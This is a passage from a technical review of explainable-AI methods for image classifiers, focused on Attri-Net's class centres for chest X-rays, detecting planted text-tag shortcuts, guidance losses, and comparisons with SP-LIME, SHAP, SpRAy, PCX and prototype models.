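Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME together with a method of this kind, SP-LIME. They put the local explanations into a table $W$, with one row per example and one column per feature. Each entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of example $i$. The global importance of a feature is

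$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a set of examples is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME repeatedly adds the example that increases the coverage most, until it reaches the number of explanations a person is willing to read. This strategy always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations of single predictions on two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same topics, because it relied on details of the posts such as the header word "Posting". This word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The second classifier, trained on cleaned data, was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0%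 accurate on the web pages.

For each setting, they asked 100 people recruited online which classifier would work better in the real world. Each person saw explanations for six documents, and each explanation had up to six words. Most people chose the better classifier, and they did so considerably more often when SP-LIME picked the documents than when the documents were picked at random.

Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to measure a feature's importance across images, because the patches that LIME highlights in one photo have no counterparts in another. Attri-Net's cells roughly correspond between X-rays, so a developer could use $|w_j f_j(x_i)|$ as the table entry. The developer would have to treat very small entries as zero, because otherwise almost any X-ray would cover all 100 cells.

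In the four-region example, SP-LIME would first pick a patient with a tag, because that patient's explanation covers everything in an untagged patient's explanation plus the tag. One image would therefore reveal the shortcut, but the developer still wouldn't know how many patients have a tag.

### Averaging absolute SHAP values

SHAP assigns each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. For a linear head whose features are treated as independent, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j\,(f_j(x) - \bar f_j)$, where $\bar f_j$ is the feature's average over all examples. Developers often rank features by their average absolute SHAP value over a dataset.

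The next table compares this ranking with each region's share of the gap between the mean logits. It assumes that half of the patients have cardiomegaly, that half of those patients have tags, and that nothing else varies within either class.

| Region | Share of the gap | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Text tag | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Lung base | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Ribs | 0 | 0 |

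The heart has the largest share of the gap, but the tag has the largest mean absolute SHAP value. The gap measures only differences between the classes. SHAP values also reflect variation within a class, and the tag varies among patients with cardiomegaly.

This makes SHAP better at detecting regions that cancel noise. In the earlier example with weights (1, −1), the noise-cancelling feature contributed nothing to the gap, but if the noise is normally distributed, that feature's mean absolute SHAP value is about 1.6, compared with about 1.8 for the other feature.

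But the absolute value removes the sign, so the ranking doesn't show whether a region counts for or against a finding. It also doesn't show which features occur together. *ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) gives the example of a loan application, which a model might reject because of low income and high debt or because of an unstable employment history. A single ranking mixes the two reasons. *ProToMEx* instead finds several typical combinations of feature values for each class, using topic models, which were developed to find themes in collections of text. All the combinations for a class form the global explanation, and those that apply to one example form its local explanation.

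### Clustering the explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues separate the different reasons behind a model's predictions by clustering heat maps. Their method, SpRAy, first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to produce a heat map for each image, which shows how the model's output is divided among the pixels. It then groups similar heat maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images.

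They applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos. The clusters showed four ways of recognising a horse:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright photos
- a source tag in wide photos
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding

About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues added one to a photo of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

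SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. A deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the photos, which was usually plain blue because of the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Clustering is less reliable when a pattern is rare. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label groups of images in datasets where very few images lacked the usual shortcut. They found that SpRAy performed poorly when the imbalance was severe and when the features were complex.

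Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, combine clustering with a measure of how unusual each prediction is. Their method, PCX, works on concepts inside a network, such as "feather" or "water", and computes how much each concept contributes to a prediction. It then describes each class by a mixture of several normal distributions, each with its own centre. For a new image with concept contributions $\nu$, the difference from the nearest centre $\mu$ is

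$$\Delta = \nu - \mu$$

Concepts with large positive entries matter more than usual, and those with large negative entries matter less. For example, for one photo of a flamingo, "water" contributed more than usual and "red colour" less.

Dreyer and colleagues' analysis of the class "carton" shows why a developer should look at both typical and unusual cases. The class centre contained a shortcut, a Chinese watermark that covered many of the photos. They also found a group of images far from the centre that showed cartons with cats inside, for which the network used the cat as evidence for a carton. When they increased the number of centres, this group got its own centre.

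Dreyer and colleagues also compared centres computed from contributions with centres computed from the network's raw internal values. In one test, they measured how well images from other, similar classes could be detected as outliers using each kind of centre. On a VGG network, contributions scored 70.9 and averaged raw values scored 55.8, where 50 is chance. This supports clustering Attri-Net's maps after multiplying them by the weights. PCX's mixture model needs a covariance matrix for each centre, and these estimates become unstable with few examples, so k-means is safer for Attri-Net's 100 cells and a small group of patients.

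### What studies with people have found

Whether local or global explanations help people understand a model better is a separate question from whether the explanations are accurate. Recent experiments rarely compare the two kinds of explanation directly.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 participants seven scenarios with local or global explanations as charts and images, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gain did not differ between local and global explanations, but this result compares only the benefit of adding text, not the explanations themselves. Participants also rated their own understanding, and such ratings can be wrong.

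*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) tested 196 participants. One group saw only accuracy percentages, and the other also saw visual explanations that were both local and global. This design can't separate the effect of local explanations from that of global ones.

Forward simulation is a more objective test, in which people predict the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes it as a common way to measure understanding, on the assumption that people can beat chance only if they have learned something about the model's rule.

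The most direct numbers come from an older experiment of this type. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people predicted the outputs of an image classifier:

| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

The global explanations didn't help and may have made the predictions slightly worse (p = 0.03, not corrected for multiple comparisons). Adding local explanations improved the predictions significantly. No group saw only local explanations, so it is unclear whether the global ones contributed to the 82%.

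Even exact weights may not be enough for people to predict a classifier's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change texts and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards, they predicted the model's output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and the explanations made no difference. This was also true of a linear model that adds up a weight for each word.

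According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists who saw local explanations based on image features were more accurate and more open to the AI's advice than those who saw global explanations based on prototypes. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a small study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, some participants found global SHAP charts completely unhelpful for understanding a decision, while most found local ones at least somewhat helpful.

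These results are unsurprising because the participants had to predict or judge individual outputs. Someone who has only the centres and weights must estimate an image's features and do the sum in their head, while a local explanation already gives the results of both steps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports mixed results for adding global explanations to local ones. The global explanations helped in some tasks where people had to decide whether to trust a data-based prediction, such as an offender's risk of reoffending. In tasks where people could check the answer by reading a text, the global explanations only added work.

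The evidence is thinner for developers looking for a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including one wolf labelled as a husky and one husky labelled as a wolf. Before seeing explanations, 12 of the 27 mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Local explanations can help people find a shortcut, but the researchers had chosen images that included the revealing ones. Sun and colleagues did not test whether people can find a shortcut from class centres and weights, and they call user studies a crucial step towards clinical use.

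## Testing whether the global view exposes a shortcut, and removing the shortcut

Sun and colleagues tested whether a shortcut they had planted would appear in Attri-Net's class centres. They put a text tag on some training X-rays, trained Attri-Net on them and scored how much of the tag showed up in the centre. When they added guidance, a training term that penalises attribution outside regions that people have marked, the tag vanished from the centre. The first result is good evidence that a class centre can display a common shortcut that always sits in the same place, but the tag's disappearance is much weaker evidence that the model trained with guidance no longer uses it.

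### A text tag on half of the enlarged hearts

Sun and colleagues added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to 50% of the CheXpert X-rays with cardiomegaly and to none of the others. Every tagged X-ray in the training data therefore shows an enlarged heart, so the tag, when present, is a more reliable indicator of the disease than any real sign.

Test accuracy wouldn't reveal the shortcut if the test X-rays had the same tags. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.85 on untagged X-rays and ranks every tagged X-ray above every X-ray without cardiomegaly. Half of the positive X-rays have a tag, so the AUC becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925, and the shortcut appears to improve the classifier.

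After training, the text was legible in the positive centre for cardiomegaly. The experiment's design helped, because a tag on half of the patients' X-rays keeps about half its strength in the average, and letters in a fixed place line up across X-rays.

The text also appeared faintly in the centres for edema, although Sun and colleagues had chosen the tagged X-rays by their cardiomegaly label. They conclude that the model also used the tag to diagnose edema, because the two conditions tend to occur together. This is plausible. Suppose 15% of patients have cardiomegaly, and 40% of them have edema, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 40% of the tagged X-rays show edema, but only about 22% of the untagged ones do, so the tag helps to predict edema too. (The clinical article they cite for the link, from 1972, is about edema without cardiomegaly, so its support is indirect.)

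But faint text in a centre doesn't prove that the edema head uses the tag. Real X-rays without edema have fewer tags, so the adversarial loss pushes the generator to remove tags from its edema counterfactuals even if the head gives those cells no weight. The findings also share the generator's filters, so a generator trained to erase the tag for cardiomegaly may leave traces of it in the edema maps. Multiplying the edema centres by the edema weights would show whether the text affects the logit, and counting the edema labels among the tagged X-rays would show whether the tag and edema are correlated in the data.

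### What the score of 0.747 means

The positive centre for cardiomegaly had a confounder sensitivity of 0.747. Sun and colleagues describe this measure in two incompatible ways: as the share of the top 10% of pixels that lie on the tag, and as the share of the tag's pixels that are in the top 10%. The original definition settles the question. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, divide by the number of pixels that the artefact covers:

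$$\text{CS} = \frac{|T \cap A_{10}|}{|T|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of pixels changed by the artefact and $A_{10}$ is the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. So 74.7% of the tag's pixels were in the top 10%, compared with an expected 10% for a random ranking.

The two readings of the 0.747 score have very different implications. The top 10% of a 320×320 map contains 10,240 pixels. If the score is the share of the tag's pixels that fall in the top 10%, a 2,000-pixel tag would have 1,494 pixels there, only about 15% of the top pixels. If the score is instead the share of the top pixels that lie on the tag, 7,649 of them would have to be on it, and the tag would fill at least about 7.5% of the image.

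Because the measure uses only ranks, it doesn't show how strong the tag is. Suppose 8,000 heart pixels in the class centre have a value of 0.3, 2,000 tag pixels have a value of 0.03 and the rest are 0. The tag's score is 1, although the tag is ten times fainter than the heart. If the heart covers 12,000 pixels instead, the score drops to 0 even though the tag hasn't changed.

The score also leaves out the linear head, because Sun and colleagues computed it from the centre alone. The tag would have scored just as high with a weight of zero. Its share of the gap between the two mean logits is more informative, and was 45% in the four-region example.

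### The earlier test with single explanations

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner designed confounder sensitivity for local explanations, and their experiment was broader than the later one with class centres. They trained classifiers to recognise cardiomegaly in CheXpert X-rays with one of three artefacts:

- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
- bright vertical lines, like those caused by foreign material in the X-ray machine
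- a slanted strip that hides part of the lower image

They added the artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive X-rays and left the negative ones unchanged. The test X-rays had the artefact in the same proportion. The AUC rose with that proportion for both Attri-Net and an ordinary ResNet50, and was almost 1 when every positive X-ray had the artefact.

They scored the explanations only on X-rays for which adding or removing the artefact changed the predicted class, up to 100 for each test. This ensured that the artefact had influenced the prediction. On the same X-rays, they also used normalised cross-correlation to measure how similar the explanations with and without the artefact were. If the artefact changes the prediction, a good explanation should change too, so lower similarity is better.

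Attri-Net and SHAP did best. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the bright lines, which only Attri-Net highlighted in a way people could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had about the same confounder sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the artefact, so its scores don't measure how much the classifier relies on it.

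However, the comparison varies both the explanation method and the classifier. SHAP explained the ResNet50's predictions, while Attri-Net explained its own, and the two classifiers may have relied on the artefacts to different degrees. In the example images, SHAP tended to highlight only the artefact, whereas Attri-Net also highlighted signs of cardiomegaly. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner suggest that this may be because the classifiers made their decisions differently.

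The filter also leaves out some results at 100% because no prediction changed class, which is surprising for classifiers whose nearly perfect AUC came from the artefact. A probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without crossing the threshold, so it would help to report the change in the logit too.

The later test of the class centre omitted the filter because there is only one centre to score. Sun and colleagues refer to the earlier experiment to support the claim that the model relied on the tag. They don't report how many of the new model's predictions changed when the tag was removed.

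### The guidance loss

To remove the shortcut, Sun and colleagues penalise the share of each map's changes that lies outside a marked region:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guid}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{h,w} G_{c,hw}\,|M_c(x)|_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} |M_c(x)|_{hw}}$$

The mask $G_c$ is 1 inside the region for finding $c$ and 0 outside, and $h$ and $w$ are the row and column of a pixel. If the absolute changes in a map add up to 100, and 60 of that is inside the mask, the loss is 0.4. Making the whole map ten times fainter doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the share of the change inside the mask.

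The formula is Rao and colleagues' energy loss. In their comparison of guidance losses, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), it was best at concentrating attribution inside the marked boxes and was more robust to annotation errors than an L1 loss. It doesn't require attribution to fill the entire box, so the explanations keep their fine detail. The L1 loss was better at making the highlighted area match the shape of the box.

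Guidance directly affects Attri-Net's predictions because it changes the linear head's only input. This is an advantage of an inherently interpretable model over an ordinary classifier, in which guidance changes a heat map that the classifier doesn't use.

### Marking regions with few annotations

Full guidance needs a marked region for every training X-ray, which only VinDr-CXR provides. ChestX-ray8 has boxes for just 880 of its 108,948 images. For the other X-rays, Sun and colleagues use a pseudo-mask, the union of all the boxes they have for a finding. The pseudo-mask works because frontal X-rays are well aligned.

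They made ChestX-ray8's pseudo-masks from the 40% of the boxes not set aside for evaluation. For CheXpert they used between 32 and 75 marked validation images per finding. For VinDr-CXR they limited themselves to 75 per finding to compare pseudo-masks with full guidance. During training, X-rays that had their own annotation kept it instead of getting a pseudo-mask.

ChestX-ray8 has no boxes for edema or consolidation, so the mask for these two was a square of 300×300 pixels, which covers 88% of the image and excludes little more than the border.

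| Dataset | Guidance | Disease sensitivity | Class sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | none | 0.207 | 0.684 | 0.873 |
| CheXpert | pseudo-masks | 0.400 | 0.622 | 0.848 |
| ChestX-ray8 | none | 0.158 | 0.951 | 0.779 |
| ChestX-ray8 | pseudo-masks | 0.327 | 0.965 | 0.774 |
| VinDr-CXR | none | 0.075 | 0.862 | 0.789 |
| VinDr-CXR | pseudo-masks | 0.156 | 0.920 | 0.773 |
| VinDr-CXR | full | 0.204 | 0.872 | 0.782 |

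Disease sensitivity, the share of attribution inside the marked region, roughly doubled on all three datasets. Guidance helped B-cos ResNet50 far less. Its disease sensitivity rose from 0.259 to 0.279 on CheXpert and from 0.235 to 0.247 on ChestX-ray8, but fell from 0.089 to 0.075 on VinDr-CXR.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the guidance loss is nearly disease sensitivity with the sign reversed. The evaluation used new X-rays and real annotations, so the gains do show that the model learned where to put its changes, but not that it recognises the disease any better.

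The gains also depend on the finding. On CheXpert, disease sensitivity rose from 0.223 to 0.623 for cardiomegaly, but only from 0.093 to 0.193 for pleural effusion. The heart is large and hardly moves, while fluid can collect in different places. On VinDr-CXR, full guidance was better than pseudo-masks on average but worse for pulmonary fibrosis (0.031 against 0.052) and pleural thickening (0.022 against 0.035).

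Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of guidance on ChestX-ray8:

| Guidance | AUC | Disease sensitivity, average | Disease sensitivity, cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.779 | 0.158 | 0.343 |
| Real boxes only | 0.782 | 0.201 | 0.447 |
| One large pseudo-box per finding | 0.775 | 0.249 | 0.582 |
| Pseudo-masks | 0.775 | 0.313 | 0.689 |
| Real boxes and pseudo-masks | 0.774 | 0.327 | 0.733 |
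| Real boxes and weighted pseudo-masks | 0.780 | 0.305 | 0.753 |

A few real boxes help a little, but most of the gain comes from extending them to X-rays without boxes. The weighted masks, which concentrate on a smaller core area, worked best for cardiomegaly and kept the AUC at 0.780. The AUCs in this table differ by less than 0.01, so they aren't evidence that guidance reduces accuracy on ChestX-ray8.

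The drop is clearer on CheXpert, from 0.873 to 0.848. The guided model may have lost accuracy because it stopped using shortcuts, in which case it should do better than the unguided model at a hospital where those shortcuts are missing. Or it may have stopped using real signs of disease outside the masks, which would make it a worse model. The official test set can't separate these explanations because its X-rays come from the same hospital as the training data. Testing both models on X-rays from another hospital would be more informative.

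### Removing the tag from the centre

For the contaminated dataset, Sun and colleagues drew a mask over the middle of the image, leaving out the tag. After they retrained the model with guidance, the new positive centre had a confounder sensitivity of 0.002, and the text no longer appeared in the picture of the centre.

A score of 0.002 is well below the 0.10 expected from a random ranking. This is unsurprising because the guidance loss penalises any change at the tag's position, and confounder sensitivity is based on changes at the same position. The result confirms that training suppressed those changes, but it doesn't show whether the predictions still depend on the tag.

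The generator still receives the corner with the tag, so it can respond to the tag by making a larger change at the heart, inside the mask. The adversarial loss may not detect this, as in the earlier example of the faintly darkened cell.

The next table shows invented numbers for three possible models. Each number is the change in the logit when a developer adds a tag to an X-ray without cardiomegaly.

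| Model | Change from the tag's cells | Change from the heart's cells | Total change | Text in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | yes |
| With guidance, tag ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| With guidance, tag still used | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | no |

Neither guided model has text in its centre, even though one of them still uses the tag. In that model, the heart looks somewhat stronger than it should. A developer might mistake this for an improvement, so the shortcut is harder to find than it was before the repair.

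A safer repair for a tag with a known position is to black out that corner in every X-ray, during training and in use, so the generator never receives the tag. Adding the same tag to an equal share of the negative X-rays also works, because the tag no longer predicts the label. Neither method needs a guidance loss. Guidance is more useful when the developer doesn't know what the shortcuts are but knows where the disease should be. Even then, it can't exclude a shortcut inside the marked region, such as a chest drain in a patient already being treated.

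### Checks on the predictions

The most direct check is to add the tag to X-rays that lack it, remove it from those that have it, and run the model again. In the CheXpert experiment this is easy, because the originals without the tag still exist. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) base a "spurious score" on this check in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the tag to inputs that the model doesn't assign to the tagged class, and the score is the share that the model then assigns to it. They call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 and normal if all its scores are below 0.1.

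The spurious score depends on the threshold. Suppose the logits of patients without cardiomegaly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adding a tag raises each logit by 3. The spurious score is then 0.98 at a threshold of 0.70, 0.79 at 0.90, and 0.43 at 0.96. Only the first passes the 0.85 mark, although the model depends on the tag equally in all three cases. The average change in the logit is 3 each time, so it is a better number to report next to the score.

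For Attri-Net, a developer can also see where the change enters:

$$z(x_{\text{tag}}) - z(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\big(f_j(x_{\text{tag}}) - f_j(x)\big)$$

The two X-rays differ only in the tag, so any change in the heart's cells must come from the generator's response to the tag. This comparison would distinguish the two guided models in the table above, and it needs only two generator runs per X-ray.

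Real tags can't be removed perfectly, so it is easier to compare the model's accuracy on tagged and untagged X-rays. If the model detects 95% of the tagged patients with cardiomegaly and 60% of the untagged ones, its overall sensitivity of 77.5% hides a serious weakness. The developer should also measure false alarms among tagged patients without cardiomegaly. The contaminated CheXpert data contain no such patients, so the developer would have to create those X-rays. A difference between subgroups is less conclusive than adding and removing the tag, because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, a hospital may print a tag only on X-rays from intensive care, where the disease is more advanced and easier to see.

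Developers can test for a shortcut without knowing what it is by covering parts of the image. *Mask of Truth* tests convolutional networks this way on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. If a model still recognises cardiomegaly with the heart covered, it must be using something else, though that could be a legitimate sign such as fluid in the lungs.

Moving the tag would test whether the class centre can still reveal it. If the text appears in a random corner of half of the positive X-rays, each corner of the centre shows it at only an eighth of its strength. If its position also shifts by a few pixels, the letters blur. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) says explanation methods often miss shortcuts partly because their positions vary like this, and that global methods also frequently miss rare ones. Its method combines saliency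 maps with maps that divide each image into segments. In tests on a dataset of real photos and a synthetic one based on ImageNet, the method found shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images. It would suit X-ray tags, since software can often locate text wherever it appears.

Randomising weights tests whether a picture reflects what the model learned. For class centres, the developer must randomise the generator, because the centres don't depend on the linear head. The check matters because the generator's last step can make white letters in an image appear in its map even if the generator has learned nothing. That step is $\tanh(x + o) - x$, where $o$ is the output of the layers before it. A white pixel has the value 1, so if $o$ is 0, the map there is $\tanh(1) - 1$, or about −0.24. The L1 penalty trains the generator to cancel this effect, and the clean centre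 of the guided model shows that the architecture doesn't force the letters into the map. Still, a centre from a randomised generator would give a baseline for the 0.747.

As a second baseline, the developer runs the contaminated X-rays through a model trained on the original X-rays without tags and averages the maps. If the text is just as visible in this centre as in the tested model's, its visibility shows that the images contain tags, not that the tested model relies on them. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner included models trained without artefacts in their test of local explanations, but the test of the class centre has no such control.

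### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help a developer who, unlike the researchers in all of these experiments, doesn't know what shortcut was planted. They trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photos of dogs, and tied one class in each dataset to a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then measured how visually similar these models' explanations were to those of normal models. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

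The table shows their results for the tag on hand X-rays. The first column of numbers compares the spurious model's explanation of a tagged image with an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag. The second compares the spurious model's explanations of untagged images with the normal model's. The third compares the normal model's explanation of a tagged image with the same ideal explanation.

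| Method | Tag shown, spurious model | No tag, spurious against normal model | Tag shown, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlight the tag if the image contains one and the model uses it. But they also highlight it considerably for a model that ignores it, which would be a false alarm. With untagged images, Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same explanations for both models, so a developer would notice nothing. The other three methods produce different explanations, but the difference is of little use to a developer who has only one model. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

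Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Among people who weren't warned about shortcuts, those who saw explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. The explanations made them more cautious, but they didn't reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, went down to a 2.

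*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) disputes this conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. Neither paper tested class centres, which have an advantage here. Adebayo and colleagues' developer fails partly because she looks at images without the tag. A class centre averages all the positive training X-rays, so nobody has to pick out the ones with the tag. If the tag is common enough, it will appear in the average.

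The developer still has to recognise the shortcut. The words "CXR-ROOM1" are easy to recognise, and Sun and colleagues knew where to look. Many real shortcuts have no clear visible shape. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the hospital where an X-ray was taken and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner among the shortcuts that medical classifiers have used. It also cites evidence that models can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. In earlier work, the same group found that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used sex and race as shortcuts. The images alone didn't show this, so the group found it by comparing attribution maps for the disease with maps for the demographic attributes.

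A developer could try the same with Attri-Net by training an extra head and set of maps for the hospital or the patient's sex, then measuring how closely the new centres resemble those for cardiomegaly. Similar centres would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, since men's and women's hearts differ in ways that matter for the diagnosis.

Success with one kind of shortcut may not carry over to another. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that different shortcuts produce different patterns of overconfidence in a network's intermediate layers, and that a shortcut's visual complexity affects both detection and repair. The paper's repair method fine-tunes a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then uses it to guide the intermediate layers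 of a second network as that network learns from the full dataset. This method needs no masks, but someone has to know enough about the shortcut to assemble the images without it.

Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding and removing shortcuts, is also limited by human effort. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that the procedure often requires domain experts to label large amounts of data, and automates part of the work. By comparison, Attri-Net needs only a few dozen marked images per finding for its pseudo-masks. A fair test of the whole approach would give developers the centres and weights of several models, only some of which have a shortcut, without telling them what to look for.

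## Choosing between class centres and other whole-model descriptions

Attri-Net describes each finding with two average pictures and a grid of 100 weights. Other interpretable classifiers describe a class with patches from training images, a few whole training images, a short list of features or a table of named concepts. These methods differ in how much a person has to look at, whether the items shown produce the prediction, what labels they require for training and how much they reduce accuracy.

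### Patches from training images

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. A deep network turns the image into a coarse grid with a list of features at each position. The model compares every position with its prototypes, which are stored lists of features from typical patches, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. A linear head scores each class with a weighted sum of these similarities. With the usual ten prototypes per class, a person would have to look through 2,000 patches to review a whole classifier for 200 bird species.

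*PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) describes its linear head as a scoring sheet, because the score for a class is the sum of the prototypes present in the image, each multiplied by its weight for that class. A local explanation shows which prototypes the model found in an image and where. The global explanation is the set of weights, mostly zero, that connect prototypes to classes.

In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) trained PIP-Net on the CUB-200 bird pictures. PIP-Net used 731 prototypes in total and about 12 for each species. Its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 86.6% for an ordinary ResNet50.

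One criticism of PIP-Net's prototypes is that they are too specific. On average, 24% of a prototype's activation fell on a single species, and for some prototypes the share was 99%. An even spread over 200 species would give 0.5%. A prototype that responds almost entirely to one species detects the whole species, so the explanation amounts to "a cardinal is a bird that looks like a cardinal". A patch that occurs in only one species can still be informative if it shows a distinctive feature, such as a red eye. But it doesn't help a reader compare two species, because their lists of prototypes have nothing in common.

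PIP-Net's global explanation also has weights but no averages, so it doesn't show how often each prototype appears. A developer can average each prototype's value over the photos of a species and multiply these averages by the weights, as for Attri-Net's cells. This calculation works for any model with a linear head.

### Do the heat maps show what a prototype responds to?

ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matched by enlarging its grid of similarities to the size of the image and displaying it as a heat map. For a photo of 224×224 pixels and a 7×7 grid, each position corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels. But the features at that position can depend on a much larger area, because the layers of a deep network mix information from neighbouring positions. If the heat map marks a bird's head, the similarity there may be high because of the head or because of the forest behind the bird, and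 the heat map looks the same in both cases.

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, review the evidence for this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that ProtoPNet's explanations can be misleading, and Sacha and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that measures how far the heat maps are from the right place. In earlier theoretical work, Wolf and co-authors concluded that a deep convolutional network can't guarantee that positions in the grid correspond to positions in the image. This also applies to PIP-Net and to XProtoNet, a prototype model for chest X-rays.

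A separate problem is that the images a prototype network treats as similar often didn't look similar to people in two studies cited by Norrenbrock and colleagues. A reader can therefore see the right patch and still misunderstand what it has in common with the new image.

In a prototype model, the linear head gives the exact contribution of each prototype to a class score, such as 3 points from prototype 12. Nauta argues that this direct relation between prototypes and classification prevents unfaithful explanations. That is true of the scores, but it doesn't establish that prototype 12 responds to the image patch shown for it.

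Another option is to change the network so that each position receives only a small patch of the image. BagNets do this and add up the evidence from all patches. The location of the evidence is then reliable, but the model can't use relations between distant parts of the image, which can make it much less accurate. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, a BagNet recognised 62.3% of dog photos correctly, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary network.

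The criticism partly applies to Attri-Net too, since its generator can change the edge of the heart in response to a text tag in the corner. But Attri-Net's map must also produce a believable counterfactual, while ProtoPNet's heat maps have no such constraint.

### Three training images per class

SIC, also called WASUP, describes each class with a few complete training images and a pixel map for each one. Its network turns an image into a list of 128 features, sets the negative ones to zero and compares the result $f$ with three support vectors $v_1^c, v_2^c, v_3^c$ for each class $c$. The logit is

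$$z_c = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{sim}(f, v_i^c)$$

where $b$ is a fixed number and the temperature $T$ keeps the logits in a suitable range.

After every pass through the training data, SIC runs k-means on the features of each class and replaces each cluster centre with the nearest real example. Every support vector therefore comes from a real training image. A model for 120 dog breeds has 360 support vectors.

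The similarity is a B-cos operation, which multiplies the length of the input $f$ by the squared cosine of the angle between $f$ and a support vector $v$. If $f$ has length 10 and its cosines with the three support vectors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the similarities are 8.1, 2.5 and 0.4. Their sum, divided by a temperature of 10, adds 1.1 to the logit. None of these terms can be negative, so SIC can only add evidence for a class, and the logit never falls below $b$.

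The layers before the comparison are also B-cos layers, so SIC can produce a pixel map for the new image and one for each support image.

Wolf and colleagues used these maps to find faults. For example, one support image for "monitor" also highlighted a keyboard, and one for "person" highlighted two ceiling lights, apparently because they resembled eyes. In a model for chest X-rays, one support image highlighted almost the whole picture. Its support vector lay close to one from the opposite class, which suggested that the network had not separated the two classes well.

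### What SIC's proof of faithfulness covers

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies six rules that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017. One rule, completeness, requires the features' contributions to add up to the output. Another, sensitivity, requires a feature to have a nonzero contribution if changing only that feature changes the output.

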